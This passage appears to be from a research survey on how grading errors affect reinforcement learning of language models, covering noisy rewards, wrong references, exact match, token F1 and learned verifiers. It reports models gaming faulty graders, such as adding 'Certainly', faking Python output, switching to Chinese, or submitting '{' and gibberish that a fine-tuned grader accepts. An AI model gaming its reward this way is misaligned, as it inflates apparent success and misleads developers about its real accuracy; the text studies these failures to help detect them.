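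A smaller Qwen model also tolerated 40%, though it learned more slowly. But Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 0 when the researchers reversed the rewards for 30% of the questions, although J was 0.4 and, in theory, learning should only have slowed. Lv and colleagues attribute this to Llama's weaker reasoning, which also showed in its poor results without noise. Their training method, PPO, may also have contributed. PPO compares a reward with a second network's estimate of the expected reward, while GRPO compares it with the rewards for the other answers in the group. A weak model gets all four answers wrong on many questions. If the program reverses the rewards for those answers, GRPO does nothing because the four rewards are equal, but PPO can reinforce all four.

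Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, explain why GRPO copes well with reversed groups. Changing every reward r to 1 − r leaves the standard deviation unchanged and reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

(1 − p) A + p (−A) = (1 − 2p) A.

Both error rates equal p, so 1 − 2p is J. Here the shrinkage is exactly J even after division by the standard deviation.

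They trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP dataset, with three unit tests each, and evaluated it on 90 others. The reward was the share of tests passed. Averaged over two late evaluations, the score was 0.890 with correct rewards and stayed within one point of that at reversal rates up to 20%. It fell by 1.4 points at 25% and 2.0 at 30%, and dropped substantially from 40% on. These numbers are uncertain because the evaluation used only 90 problems. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. A small check on graduate-level science questions also found little effect, with a best score of 0.600 under correct rewards and 0.603 with 30% of groups reversed.

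Flipping single answers did more harm than flipping whole groups at the same rate. The table shows the best scores at a rate of 10%, mostly from one or two runs per setting:

| What the program flips | Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results of a group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test, for the whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All results of a single answer | 0.864 | 0.866 |
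| Single test results | 0.854 | 0.875 |

The expected reward is the same in all four kinds of noise, so the difference must come from what happens within a group. Suppose all eight answers to an easy question are correct. Reversing every grade in the group gives eight zeros and no update. If the program flips only one grade, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38, so the policy moves away from a correct answer. At a flip rate of 10%, this happens to at least one of the eight answers in 57% of such groups. These errors average out over many groups, but they add noise to training. Lv and colleagues, however, didn't test single flips because they expected them to slow learning without much effect on the final result.

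Experiments with group-level noise also can't show whether false positives or false negatives are worse. Plesner and colleagues tried unequal error rates, deciding once per group whether to reject all correct answers and, separately, whether to accept all wrong ones. The advantages reverse if both happen, but if only one happens, all rewards in the group are equal and the group has no effect. The average advantage is again J times the true one, and swapping the two error rates changes nothing.

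### When random errors lower the final accuracy

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) proves that corrupted rewards weaken the learning signal and lead to a strictly worse policy. Its experiments on mathematics and code used rewards flipped independently at fixed rates. Gupta and Joshi report that the losses ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model.

This seems to contradict the prediction that noise affects only the rate of learning because the experiments used a different setup. They used a fixed number of passes through the data, so a model that learned more slowly also finished with lower accuracy. They also used a KL penalty, a term that pulls the policy back towards the model it started from. Rad and colleagues show that with this penalty, the share of wrong answers settles where the reward and the penalty balance. A smaller J weakens the effect of the reward but not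 of the penalty, so the policy settles closer to the starting model. If the penalty is strong, the improvement is roughly proportional to J/σ, and longer training doesn't recover the improvement lost to noise.

The experiments also left out clipping, which usually limits how far one update can change the policy. When the researchers restored it in a short test, the result under noise improved by about 6 points, so the wrong rewards did not cause all of the loss.

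### Wrong reference answers

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied training on wrong references taken from a model's own mistakes. They started from an existing dataset of supposedly wrong answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but found that 8 of the 20 answers they sampled were correct. These false negatives occurred because the checker used to build the dataset missed equivalent forms, and because some problems had several valid answers but only one reference.

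Zhu and Kang used GRPO to train a model on 12,769 problems with wrong references, which remained after cleaning removed 16.4% of the data. Compared with the same model trained on correct references, it scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on problems from the AIME and AMC math competitions. The average drop in score grew with the share of wrong references, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%.

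Calculating J for each question helps to explain the damage. On a question with a wrong reference, the checker rejects every correct answer, so the false-negative rate is 1 and J is minus the false-positive rate. J is negative whenever the model sometimes gives the reference's wrong answer. These references came from the model's own mistakes, which it often repeated, so its average training reward was 149% higher than with correct references. Zhu and Kang describe a confirmation loop in which training reinforces mistakes that the model already tends to make. If 10% of a dataset has such references, J averaged over all questions is still high, but training on those questions pushes the model toward wrong answers.

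Accuracy didn't fall to zero even when every reference was wrong, presumably because the test problems were different from the training problems. A wrong answer learned for one problem doesn't carry over to another, but habits such as putting the answer in a box do. Rewarding the model for boxing any answer, right or wrong, worked as well as using the wrong references or up to 5.6 points better. The model trained on wrong references solved more problems than the untrained model when each had one attempt per problem, but fewer when each had several.

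References drawn at random from 1 to 1,000 were worse still, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting accuracy. This may be because an answer almost never matches such a reference, but when one answer in a group of 16 does, its advantage is 3.87, so training strongly reinforces an answer that matched by chance.

The same researchers also tested the effect of human annotation errors. In their sample of 600 database-query tasks, 62% had such errors, and they corrected these 372 tasks by hand. Models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original tasks than on the corrected ones.

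### Why these results differ

The experiments tested different kinds of noise, which could explain why they seem to disagree on whether noise matters. Plesner and colleagues draw new errors every time a question comes up, so the errors partly cancel over a run. Suppose a question comes up five times and the grader reverses its group 30% of the time. With new errors each time, most of the five updates point the wrong way for only 16% of such questions. If the errors are permanent, all five point the wrong way for 30% of questions. Zhu and Kang raise this difference as an objection to Lv and colleagues, since a rule-based checker gives the same answer the same verdict every time. So do exact match and a similarity score with a fixed embedding model.

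Whether a loss is small also depends on the baseline. Lv and colleagues compared 72.02% with a starting accuracy of 5%, which makes the gap to 75.85% look minor. But they also tried a reward that ignored the answer and counted phrases such as "First, I need to", and accuracy peaked at 70.21% before declining. Compared with that peak, checking the answers added at most 5.6 points, and the model trained on reversed rewards kept only 1.8 of them. The peaks are too noisy for these differences to be precise, but most of the rise from 5% clearly didn't require correct grades.

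### Do errors within a group occur independently?

The formula with J assumes that one grading error doesn't make another more likely. Gupta and Joshi cite a second study by Xin, *Are Verifier Errors Independent within a GRPO Group?* (2026), which examined groups of eight answers from Qwen2.5 models and found an intraclass correlation of 0.53. This measure is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if the grader misjudges either all the answers in a group or none. At 0.53, eight verdicts provide roughly as much information about the error rate as 1.7 independent ones.

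If its errors are independent, the string grader that rejects 38% of correct answers will reject some correct answers to every question, which slows learning on all of them. If its errors on the same question have a correlation of 1, it will reject every correct answer to 38% of the questions and grade the rest perfectly. The average J is 0.62 in both cases, but in the second case the policy learns nothing from 38% of the questions, however long it trains. Exact match can produce this pattern when the stored answer has an unusual form that the model never writes.

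The correlation may overstate the problem because, as Gupta and Joshi note, shared difficulty could explain part of it. A false negative requires a correct answer, so easy questions give the grader more chances to make one than hard questions do. Even if difficulty does explain part of the correlation, the overall J would be a poor guide to any single question. If the grader accepts some wordings of the right answer and rejects others, its errors also depend on wording, which the policy can change, and the policy may learn to exploit them.

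### Random rewards that raise accuracy

Training can raise accuracy even when J = 0, where the grades contain no information and should have no effect. *Spurious Rewards* (2025), which Gupta and Joshi discuss, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards and raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and on AIME 2025, a newer competition, the gains largely disappeared.

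There are several competing explanations. *Spurious Rewards* points to clipping, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability. A typical limit allows a rise of at most a fifth. A token with a probability of 0.01 can then rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 is not restricted, because its ceiling would be 1.08. Random rewards push in both directions equally, but clipping holds back rare tokens more than common ones, so the model does more of what it already did. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing code, which helps it with mathematics.

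*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model completed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new test that neither model could have memorised, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Random rewards may therefore only help the model recall what it has memorised.

A third group of researchers, also cited by Gupta and Joshi, calculated that clipping has too small an effect to explain the gains. They also found gains in models outside the Qwen family, and they think the strength of the model matters more. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards helped Llama too, but only on two kinds of task, which suggests a model benefits where it is already capable. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so they don't settle the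 question.

None of these explanations depends on the grader, so a rise in accuracy doesn't show that a reward works. If someone trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on embedding similarity and gained 21 points on MATH-500, the similarity scores might have contributed nothing. In the original experiment, the correct reward raised accuracy by 29.1 points, which was 7.7 more than the random reward did, so correct grades accounted for 7.7 points of the gain. Gupta and Joshi recommend comparing every reward with a random reward and a format-only reward, on more than one model family and on tests newer than the model. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

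## What happens when the model can learn the grader's errors?

When errors are random and J is positive, a model can raise its expected reward only by answering correctly more often. Egashira and colleagues call an error systematic if its probability also depends on the question or on a property of the answer, such as its format, a word it contains or its distance from the reference. Training can teach the model to produce or avoid such properties in its answers.

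### Why the error rate moves

The false-positive rate is an average over the wrong answers that the policy currently writes. Under random error, every wrong answer has the same chance b of passing, so the average stays at b whatever the policy writes. Suppose instead that a grader accepts every wrong answer that contains the word "Certainly" and rejects all other wrong answers. Its false-positive rate is then the share of wrong answers that contain the word. If 4 of 80 wrong answers contain it, the rate is 5%. If training makes the word more common, so that 60 of 80 contain it, the rate rises to 75% even though the grader hasn't changed.

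Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the spread of such a pattern obeys the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Let s be 1 if an answer contains the pattern and 0 if not, and let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies the answer's probability. If f is the share of answers with the pattern, its change in one step is

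Δf = Cov(ω, s) = f (m − 1),

where m is the average of ω among the answers that contain the pattern. With m = 1.2, a pattern in 10% of answers rises to 12%, one in 0.1% rises to 0.12%, and one that never occurs can't spread at all.

Training can reinforce a pattern without any grading error if the pattern tends to occur in correct answers. Soubki and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic in which each question came with a suggested answer, and they rewarded only correct choices. When at least half of the suggestions in training were right, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. A faulty grader can reinforce a pattern further by also rewarding wrong answers that contain it.

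Suppose a grader gives a reward of 1 to every correct answer and to every wrong answer that contains the word "Certainly", and 0 to the rest. Let c be the share of answers that are correct, and assume that the word is equally common in correct and wrong answers. Wrong answers get f on average, so being correct adds 1 − f. Answers without the word get c on average, so using the word adds 1 − c. With c = 0.2 and f = 0.05, being correct adds 0.95 and using the word adds 0.80, so training pushes the policy towards both. Once 90% of answers contain the word, being correct adds only 0.10. Since the grader rejects no correct answers, its J is also 1 − f. A measurement before training would give J = 0.95, close to perfect, but J then falls as the word spreads.

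### Planting faults in a perfect grader

To observe this, Egashira and colleagues trained models on sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 = 79.637, because a program can grade these without error. They added one fault at a time to the perfect grader and recorded both the faulty grade and the true one for every answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with 64 new questions per step and four answers per question. They set the difficulty so that the models started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% with a perfect grader.

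The table gives the share of correct answers on 500 new questions after training, rounded to whole percentages:

| Planted fault | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 21% | 16% |
| None | 86% | 94% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82% | 87% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84% | 80% |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a displayed formula | 85% | 93% |
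| Rejects correct answers that contain no displayed formula | 85% | 85% |
| Accepts numbers within 10% of the reference | 69% | 54% |
| Accepts numbers within 100% of the reference | 67% | 51% |
| Accepts any answer with the word "Certainly" | 64% | 54% |
| Accepts any answer with the word "python" | 1% | 2% |

Egashira and colleagues sort the runs by how the true reward changes during training. In a delay, it rises more slowly than with a perfect grader but reaches a similar level. In a plateau, it levels off below that level. In a collapse, it eventually falls. Random errors and systematic rejection of correct answers caused delays, while systematic acceptance of wrong answers caused plateaus and collapses. The same outcomes appeared with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

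"Delay" may understate the effect in some of the OLMo runs. When the grader rejected half of the model's correct answers at random, the model finished more than 13 points behind, and it isn't clear that further training would have closed the gap.

### Rejections that the model can avoid

The displayed formula, which opens with "\[" in LaTeX, was the most common formatting in runs with a perfect grader. When the grader rejected answers containing it, the models first stopped using it. That eliminated the false negatives, and the grades were correct from then on.

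In the most extreme test, the grader rejected every answer that a language-detection program classified as English. The false-negative rate began close to 1 because the models wrote almost everything in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the detector. The false-negative rate fell quickly for both models and accuracy then rose, though later than in the other runs. The reward curve would look healthy in a training log, and only someone who read the answers would notice that Qwen had switched to Chinese.

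The policy can learn to avoid a rejection like this only if it already sometimes writes an answer the grader accepts. If a grader rejects every answer to questions from some field, all rewards in those groups of answers are 0 and the policy learns nothing about the field.

### Near misses

In another test, the grader accepted numbers close to the reference. For the sum above, a tolerance of 10% accepts anything from about 71.7 to 87.6. The false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50, so the grader was accepting almost every wrong answer the models wrote. All four answers to a question usually got a reward of 1, so every advantage was zero and progress stopped. A tolerance ten times as wide made little further difference.

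The plateau also hides a drop in the share of questions that OLMo answered correctly at least once in 16 attempts. That share was 76% before training and only 68 to 70% after training with near-miss acceptance, compared with 96% after training with a perfect grader.

Egashira and colleagues suggest that accuracy stalled rather than collapsed because learning to get close to the right number still moves a model toward the right answer. But the result depends on the starting model. When they started with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, accepting near misses made accuracy collapse at every tolerance they tried except the smallest, 0.01%, where it stalled. This is probably because the model could already get close to the answer, so it earned no extra reward for improving.

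In a further test, the researchers halved the accepted range and put it entirely above or entirely below the correct number. This grader accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training than the one with a range on both sides, but the result was worse, especially for OLMo, so choosing between the two by their initial error rates would have meant choosing the worse one. With a range on both sides, the safest number to aim for is the correct one. With a one-sided range of 79.6 to 87.6, an imprecise model is safer aiming for the middle, about 83.6, which is always wrong. The false-positive rate again ended close to 1.

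### Why one word stalls learning and another destroys it

The grader that accepted "Certainly" left Qwen at 64%, while the one that accepted "python" left it at 0.6%, even though both followed the same kind of rule. Besides adding the word, the models adopted the style of writing in which it usually occurs. Answers that began with "Certainly!" continued with ordinary, mostly correct arithmetic. Those with "python" contained a short program followed by an invented output. For the sum above, one such answer gave −33.054.

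To measure how well a pattern t goes together with correctness, Egashira and colleagues define its conditional advantage,

C(t) = (1/|S_t|) Σ A*(y_i),

where S_t is the set of answers that contain the pattern, the sum runs over those answers, and A* is the advantage that a perfect grader would give. Take a group with two correct and two wrong answers, whose true advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the pattern occurs only in the two correct answers, C is +1. If it occurs in one correct and one wrong answer, C is 0, and if it occurs only in the two wrong ones, C is −1.

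The researchers then tested many patterns, using three-word phrases because these are tied to a style of writing more closely than single words. From 10,240 answers by the untrained OLMo model they selected phrases that occurred in 5 to 15% of answers. They trained one model on each of the 30 phrases with a positive C, and one on each of about 30 phrases drawn at random from the 119 with a negative C. In each run the grader accepted any answer that contained the phrase. Four of the runs show the range of outcomes:

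| Accepted phrase | Conditional advantage | Share of answers at the start | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive C spread even if they were uncommon at first, and they led to a plateau. Common phrases with a negative C led to a collapse. With "reason step by", the model kept repeating its instructions and gave no answer. Less common phrases with a negative C tended to disappear, and the model learned almost as well as with a perfect grader.

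The initial error rate doesn't distinguish these cases. "To the result" and "reason step by" were about equally common at first, but one run ended at 0.68 and the other at 0.02. Since about 84% of the untrained model's answers were wrong, accepting "reason step by" gave a false-positive rate of at most 15%, and therefore a J of at least 0.85. J can't be negative for any grader that accepts all correct answers, so the theory of random errors never predicts a collapse for such a grader.

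Conditional advantage doesn't predict the outcome by itself either, as the last two rows show. Multiplying it by the frequency, as Gupta and Joshi do when they summarise the result, doesn't solve the problem. The product has a larger magnitude for "to the result" than for "reason step by", but only the "reason step by" run collapsed. The evidence also covers a narrow range of frequencies, since the rarest phrases tested still occurred in 5% of answers.

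### How common must accepted errors be?

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a formula that may explain why both factors matter. They assume a fixed grader that accepts all correct answers and some wrong ones, and training that follows the exact gradient of the average reward. Let p be the share of answers that the grader accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The vectors g, h and n are the directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to make correct answers, accepted wrong answers and rejected answers more likely. The log-odds that an accepted answer is wrong then change at the rate

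p(1 − p) [ (h − g)·(g − n) + q |h − g|² ].

The first term in the brackets is negative if learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also makes accepted errors less likely relative to correct answers. The second term is never negative, and it grows with q. So a pattern that goes against correctness can die out while it is rare among the accepted answers, but take over if it starts out common. This fits the "let me verify" and "reason step by" runs, though Moya and colleagues didn't analyse them.

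The formula depends on the share of errors among accepted answers, which can be large even if the false-positive rate is small. OLMo was right about 16% of the time before training. If every answer with "reason step by" was wrong, these answers made up about 44% of those accepted, compared with 27% for "let me verify". In simulations by Moya and colleagues, accuracy rose when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell from the beginning at 50%.

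They also tested a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules. The grader checked only the last two digits. Each question included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying the hint always earned a reward. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% answers that the grader would reject. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test questions, but only 2.2% of the answers were correct. These figures show that a model can learn to exploit a grader's error, but they don't show what is typical, because the researchers made this error unusually easy to find.

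Moya and colleagues also prove that no one can tell from the questions, answers and grades of a training run whether the grader is accepting errors. The policy would receive the same rewards, and so develop in the same way, if every accepted answer were correct. To find out, someone has to check at least some of the accepted answers by other means. Calculating conditional advantage also requires the true grades.

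### Errors that are hard to exploit

Some systematic errors do little damage because the policy can't trigger them reliably. In one of Egashira and colleagues' tests, the grader accepted wrong answers whose length fell within a certain range. In most settings, the false-positive rate stayed below 0.3 and the errors only delayed learning. The damage was greatest for lengths of around 300 tokens, probably because the models' answers naturally settle near that length.

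An error that occurs only some of the time is also harder to exploit. When the grader accepted "python" answers 80% of the time, training was slow but didn't collapse completely. Qwen's true reward fell at first and began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, both models learned nearly as well as with a perfect grader, probably because a "python" answer then earns less reward on average than doing the arithmetic once the model gets more than half of its sums right.

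### What this suggests about exact match and embedding similarity

Egashira and colleagues planted their faults and used no embeddings, so applying their results to the two graders is an inference.

Exact match errs mostly by rejecting correct answers for their form, and a policy can often learn to avoid this. If the references are short phrases, it can learn to write "1995" and leave out the rest of the sentence. Training would then be slower but would still improve the model. However, this works only if many questions accept the same form. A policy can't predict that one reference is in centimetres and the next in metres, so no single form will avoid all such rejections.

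The form must also vary between answers to the same question, because GRPO learns only from differences within a group. Xin found that the correlation between errors in the same group depended on the form of the answer. It was close to 0 for answers with units and 0.09 for those with trailing spaces, but 0.47 for fractions, 0.66 for intervals and 0.69 for roots. When the correlation is low, a group can contain both accepted and rejected versions of a correct answer, and the policy can learn which to prefer, but when it is high, the checker tends to grade the whole group wrongly.

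Programs that compare values can accept near misses too. The cascade in Xin's earlier audit of mathematics checkers accepts answers within 0.01% of the reference. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct stopped improving on decimal sums at the same tolerance, so even a tolerance this small may be too wide for some tasks.

Embedding similarity with a threshold is more like near-miss acceptance, because it accepts any answer close enough to the reference. If the comparison holds, the policy would learn to write answers that fall inside the accepted region. The policy has no access to the reference, but it can often predict what kind of answer is expected, such as a city or a date, and write something of that kind for every question. The false-positive rate would rise, and most groups would stop producing updates.

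We might expect a worse result than in the arithmetic experiment, because a near miss in arithmetic is at least approximately right, whereas an answer with a similar embedding may only look right. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 models on phrases such as "3 meters". In the two models they examined most closely, "2.5 meters" was more similar to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", presumably because of the shared ".5". Across all 24 models, similarity scores correctly identified which of two measurements was closer to a third 68% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. A policy rewarded for such similarity wouldn't necessarily get closer to the correct quantity.

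The accepted region may also be badly centred. In Frias's tests, reversals scored higher than faithful restatements in different words, so a grader that receives such answers would rate many wrong ones as closer to the reference than correct ones. This is more like the one-sided range, which did more damage in the arithmetic experiment.

### Whether an error can be exploited matters more than its rate

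Gupta and Joshi conclude from their review that the harm from a grading error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. They call a systematic false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Exploitable false positives make training plateau or collapse. Random errors mostly slow learning, and systematic errors that the policy can't trigger either reduce accuracy gradually or do limited harm.

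*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* gives an example of frequent grading errors that the policy didn't exploit. Gupta and Joshi report that weak programming tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20. The faulty programs that passed looked like honest attempts and shared no trick that the model could have learned.

Accuracy on a fixed set of answers is therefore not enough to judge a grader as a reward. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reached the same conclusion for language models that grade mathematics and science answers. Inserting empty characters or garbled text easily fooled all the graders that write out their verdicts, including those specially trained for the task.

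Gupta and Joshi say the outcome also depends on the starting model and the training setup, not just the type of error. The starting model matters because a policy that never writes the trigger can't learn to use it. When Egashira and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with the "python" fault, the model never wrote the word, and training went about as well as with a perfect grader. The training setup includes the length of training, any penalty for moving away from the starting model, and how often the policy can earn rewards by answering correctly.

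Gupta and Joshi took the distinction between random and systematic errors from Egashira and colleagues and applied it to the other studies, so the review's conclusion isn't fully independent of the arithmetic experiment. They compared only the direction of the effects, not their size, because the studies used different models, training budgets and standards of correctness. The evidence comes mostly from mathematics and Qwen models, and seldom from models with more than 32 billion parameters. Several central results rest on a single training run or a single policy-grader pair. Gupta and Joshi consider the largest gap to be the lack of a theory of exploitable errors under GRPO. The formula from Moya and colleagues fills part of this gap, but it leaves out false negatives and the division by the group's standard deviation.

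## What happens when string matching is the reward?

In the arithmetic experiments with planted faults, a grader that rejected correct answers for their format slowed learning but didn't stop it. String rules make roughly this kind of error. According to Gupta and Joshi, these rules became popular as rewards with DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model whose developers combined rule-based rewards with GRPO. A rule takes little compute and needs no human annotation, and people widely assumed it would be hard for models to exploit. The developers of PRIME, a training method, called exact match unhackable.

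### How many correct answers do the rules reject?

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times each. They graded the answers with Prime Verifier, a widely used checker that recognises some equivalent formulas. It rejected 226,000 answers that had a properly boxed result. Two large language models then re-examined the rejected answers and agreed that 87,000 of them, or 38.5%, were correct. The researchers read 200 of these and disagreed with the models' verdict on only one.

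The false-negative rate is much lower than 38.5%, because the model wrote about a million answers in all. The checker accepted at most about 774,000 of them, so it rejected roughly a tenth of the correct answers, or somewhat more. The most common cause of these rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting, such as a missing space, and then notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

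*From Accuracy to Robustness* found similar rates for three other checkers on four mathematics datasets, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard. About 99% or more of the answers they accepted were correct. On average, they accepted 86% to 93% of the correct answers, depending on the checker. For example, they failed to match 45° with π/4. On general science questions, they accepted only 35% to 58% of the correct answers.

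The checkers also missed more correct answers from stronger models. The researchers attribute this to stronger models solving harder problems, whose answers are more complicated to compare. If so, a rule that works well at the start of training may become less accurate as the policy improves.

### Re-checking the rejections

Xu and colleagues also measured how false negatives affect training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on difficult problems, with groups of eight answers. Early on, Prime Verifier marked every answer wrong in 50% of the groups, while the two language models did so in only 35%. So in 15% of the groups, the policy had solved the problem at least once but got no update from it. The gap later narrowed, but about a fifth of all answers were still false negatives. The policy evidently didn't learn to avoid them, perhaps because no single way of writing an answer matches every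 reference.

As a remedy, the researchers fine-tuned TinyV, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 159,000 labelled examples. It reads the problem, the reference and the answer, and returns "True" or "False". It runs only when the rule rejects an answer, so it adds only 6% overhead to training. TinyV can overturn the rejection of a correct answer, but it can't catch a wrong answer that the rule has accepted, and its own mistakes can add false positives.

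The table gives the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved after training. The first two columns use the same 5,000 training problems, and the third uses 5,000 others whose answers are easy to check:

| Test | Rule alone | Rule, then TinyV | Rule alone, easily checked problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.64 | 68.68 | 53.01 |
| MATH | 72.40 | 73.40 | 72.60 |
| AMC | 44.58 | 43.37 | 38.55 |
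| Olympiad | 31.65 | 32.40 | 32.54 |
| Average | 51.82 | 54.46 | 49.18 |

Almost all of the improvement in the average comes from HardVerify-Math, a test of 250 problems that Xu and colleagues compiled because the answers are hard to check with rules. The average over the other three tests rose by only 0.2 points. Judging by the percentages, the drop on AMC is a single problem. They had also picked training problems on which the checker was known to reject correct answers, so the gain would probably be smaller on an ordinary mix. In a second experiment, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average rose from 57.17 to 59.97, and the three ordinary tests improved by 1.6 points.

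A developer could avoid false negatives by training only on problems with simple answers, as *DAPO* does by rewriting every answer as an integer. But this may hurt performance. In the last column, the model trained on easily checked problems did worst on HardVerify-Math, though the two sets of training problems may differ in other ways too.

### Why a more accurate grader adds so little

*From Accuracy to Robustness* also used a model to re-check answers that a rule had rejected, and compared several models for this job. One came from *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned 14 language models to grade answers. All 14 were more than 95% accurate on the *xVerify* tests, while no rule-based program reached 80%.

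The table below shows what these graders achieved as rewards for Qwen2.5-7B. The first column of figures is the share of correct answers that each grader accepted on a fixed set of answers from another model:

| Grader | Correct answers accepted | AIME 2024 after training | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 93.5% | 15.3 | 55.0 |
| Rule, then a general-purpose 1.5B model | 96.8% | 20.4 | 57.3 |
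| Rule, then the same model fine-tuned to grade | 97.3% | 17.8 | 55.6 |
| Rule, then xVerify (3B) | 97.7% | 21.7 | – |
| Rule, then general-verifier (1.5B) | 98.7% | 18.4 | 57.0 |

Adding a general-purpose model to the rule raised the average by 2.3 points and lengthened training by about a quarter. Beyond that, a grader's accuracy on fixed answers no longer predicted the result of training. General-verifier, another model trained for grading, wrongly rejected less than half as many correct answers as the general-purpose model, but the policy trained with it scored slightly lower. The run with xVerify had the best AIME 2024 score, by 1.3 points. However, the test has only 30 problems, and xVerify's score comes from a late training step, while the others come from each run's best checkpoint.

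Part of the explanation is that xVerify's large lead over the rules came from a broader task than mathematical training. Hugging Face's Math-Verify was 65.9% accurate on the whole xVerify test but 86.7% on its mathematics questions. The test also included multiple choice, short answers and classification, which Math-Verify isn't built to grade. Half of the test's prompt templates didn't tell the model how to mark its final answer. In training, the prompt can specify the answer format, which prevents many of the failures that a fine-tuned grader is good at correcting.

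The rule alone also left little room for improvement. When a grader accepts hardly any wrong answers, Youden's J is close to the share of correct answers that it accepts. Switching from the rule alone to the best combination in the table raises J from about 0.93 to 0.98, which strengthens the average learning signal by only about 6%. The 2.3-point gain from the general-purpose model is larger than this suggests. One possible reason is that the correct answers the rule rejects cluster on certain questions, and the policy learns nothing from those questions when the rule is the only grader. Ordinary variation between runs could also account for some of the gain.

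The tests may also understate TinyV's benefit. Xu and colleagues scored MATH, AMC and the Olympiad problems with Prime Verifier, so a policy got no credit for correct answers that Prime Verifier can't match. They used a language model to score HardVerify-Math, where TinyV's advantage was large.

If these explanations are right, a better grader should help more where the rule grades poorly. In science, the rule accepted only 47% of correct answers, and adding general-verifier raised the trained policy's score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, from 41.4% to 45.0%. This fits the prediction, but the support is weak because the gain is about seven of 198 questions.

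The result in the third row of the table has a different cause. Fine-tuning made the 1.5B grader more accurate on ordinary answers, but after about 450 training steps the policy learned to exploit it. The policy began submitting a single character such as "{" or long stretches of meaningless text, which the grader accepted. The reward jumped while GPT-4o's verdicts on the same kind of output became less favorable. The policy's score on the science questions fell from 36.4% before training to 35.9% after. By contrast, xVerify's rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. xVerify gives a verdict without first writing out any reasoning, and the researchers think this leaves less for a policy to manipulate.

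### Exact match and token F1 for search agents

Search agents are language models that send queries to a search engine before they answer. Developers often train them on questions with short factual answers, using exact match or token F1 as the reward. Wan and colleagues cite seven earlier agents trained on token F1.

Both rewards favour short answers, but they do so differently. Suppose the reference has k words and a correct answer of n words contains all of them. Precision is then k/n and recall is 1, so

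F1 = 2k / (n + k).

If the reference is "1995", token F1 gives 0.67 to the answer "in 1995" and 0.25 to a seven-word sentence containing the year. Exact match gives 0 to both. A policy that writes only full sentences therefore gets 0 for every answer in the group under exact match and learns nothing. Token F1 gives shorter sentences a higher reward, so the policy can gradually learn to answer briefly.

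Token F1 can also penalize extra words too heavily. If four correct answers get rewards of 1, 1, 0.67 and 0.67, dividing by the standard deviation turns the advantages into +1, +1, −1 and −1. Two right answers and two wrong ones would get the same values, so one unnecessary word is penalized as much as an error. Search agents can still reason at length, because they put the final answer between special tags and the program grades only that part.

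Token F1 can also reward hedging, unlike exact match. Under exact match, naming two candidates always earns 0, so the best policy is to name the most likely one. Under token F1, an answer that lists two one-word names, one of them right, has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, for a score of 0.67. If the policy gives one name a 40% chance of being right and another 30%, naming only the first earns 0.40 on average, and listing both earns 0.7 × 0.67 = 0.47. Putting "or" between the names lowers the average to 0.35, so the reward favours a bare list over a proper sentence.

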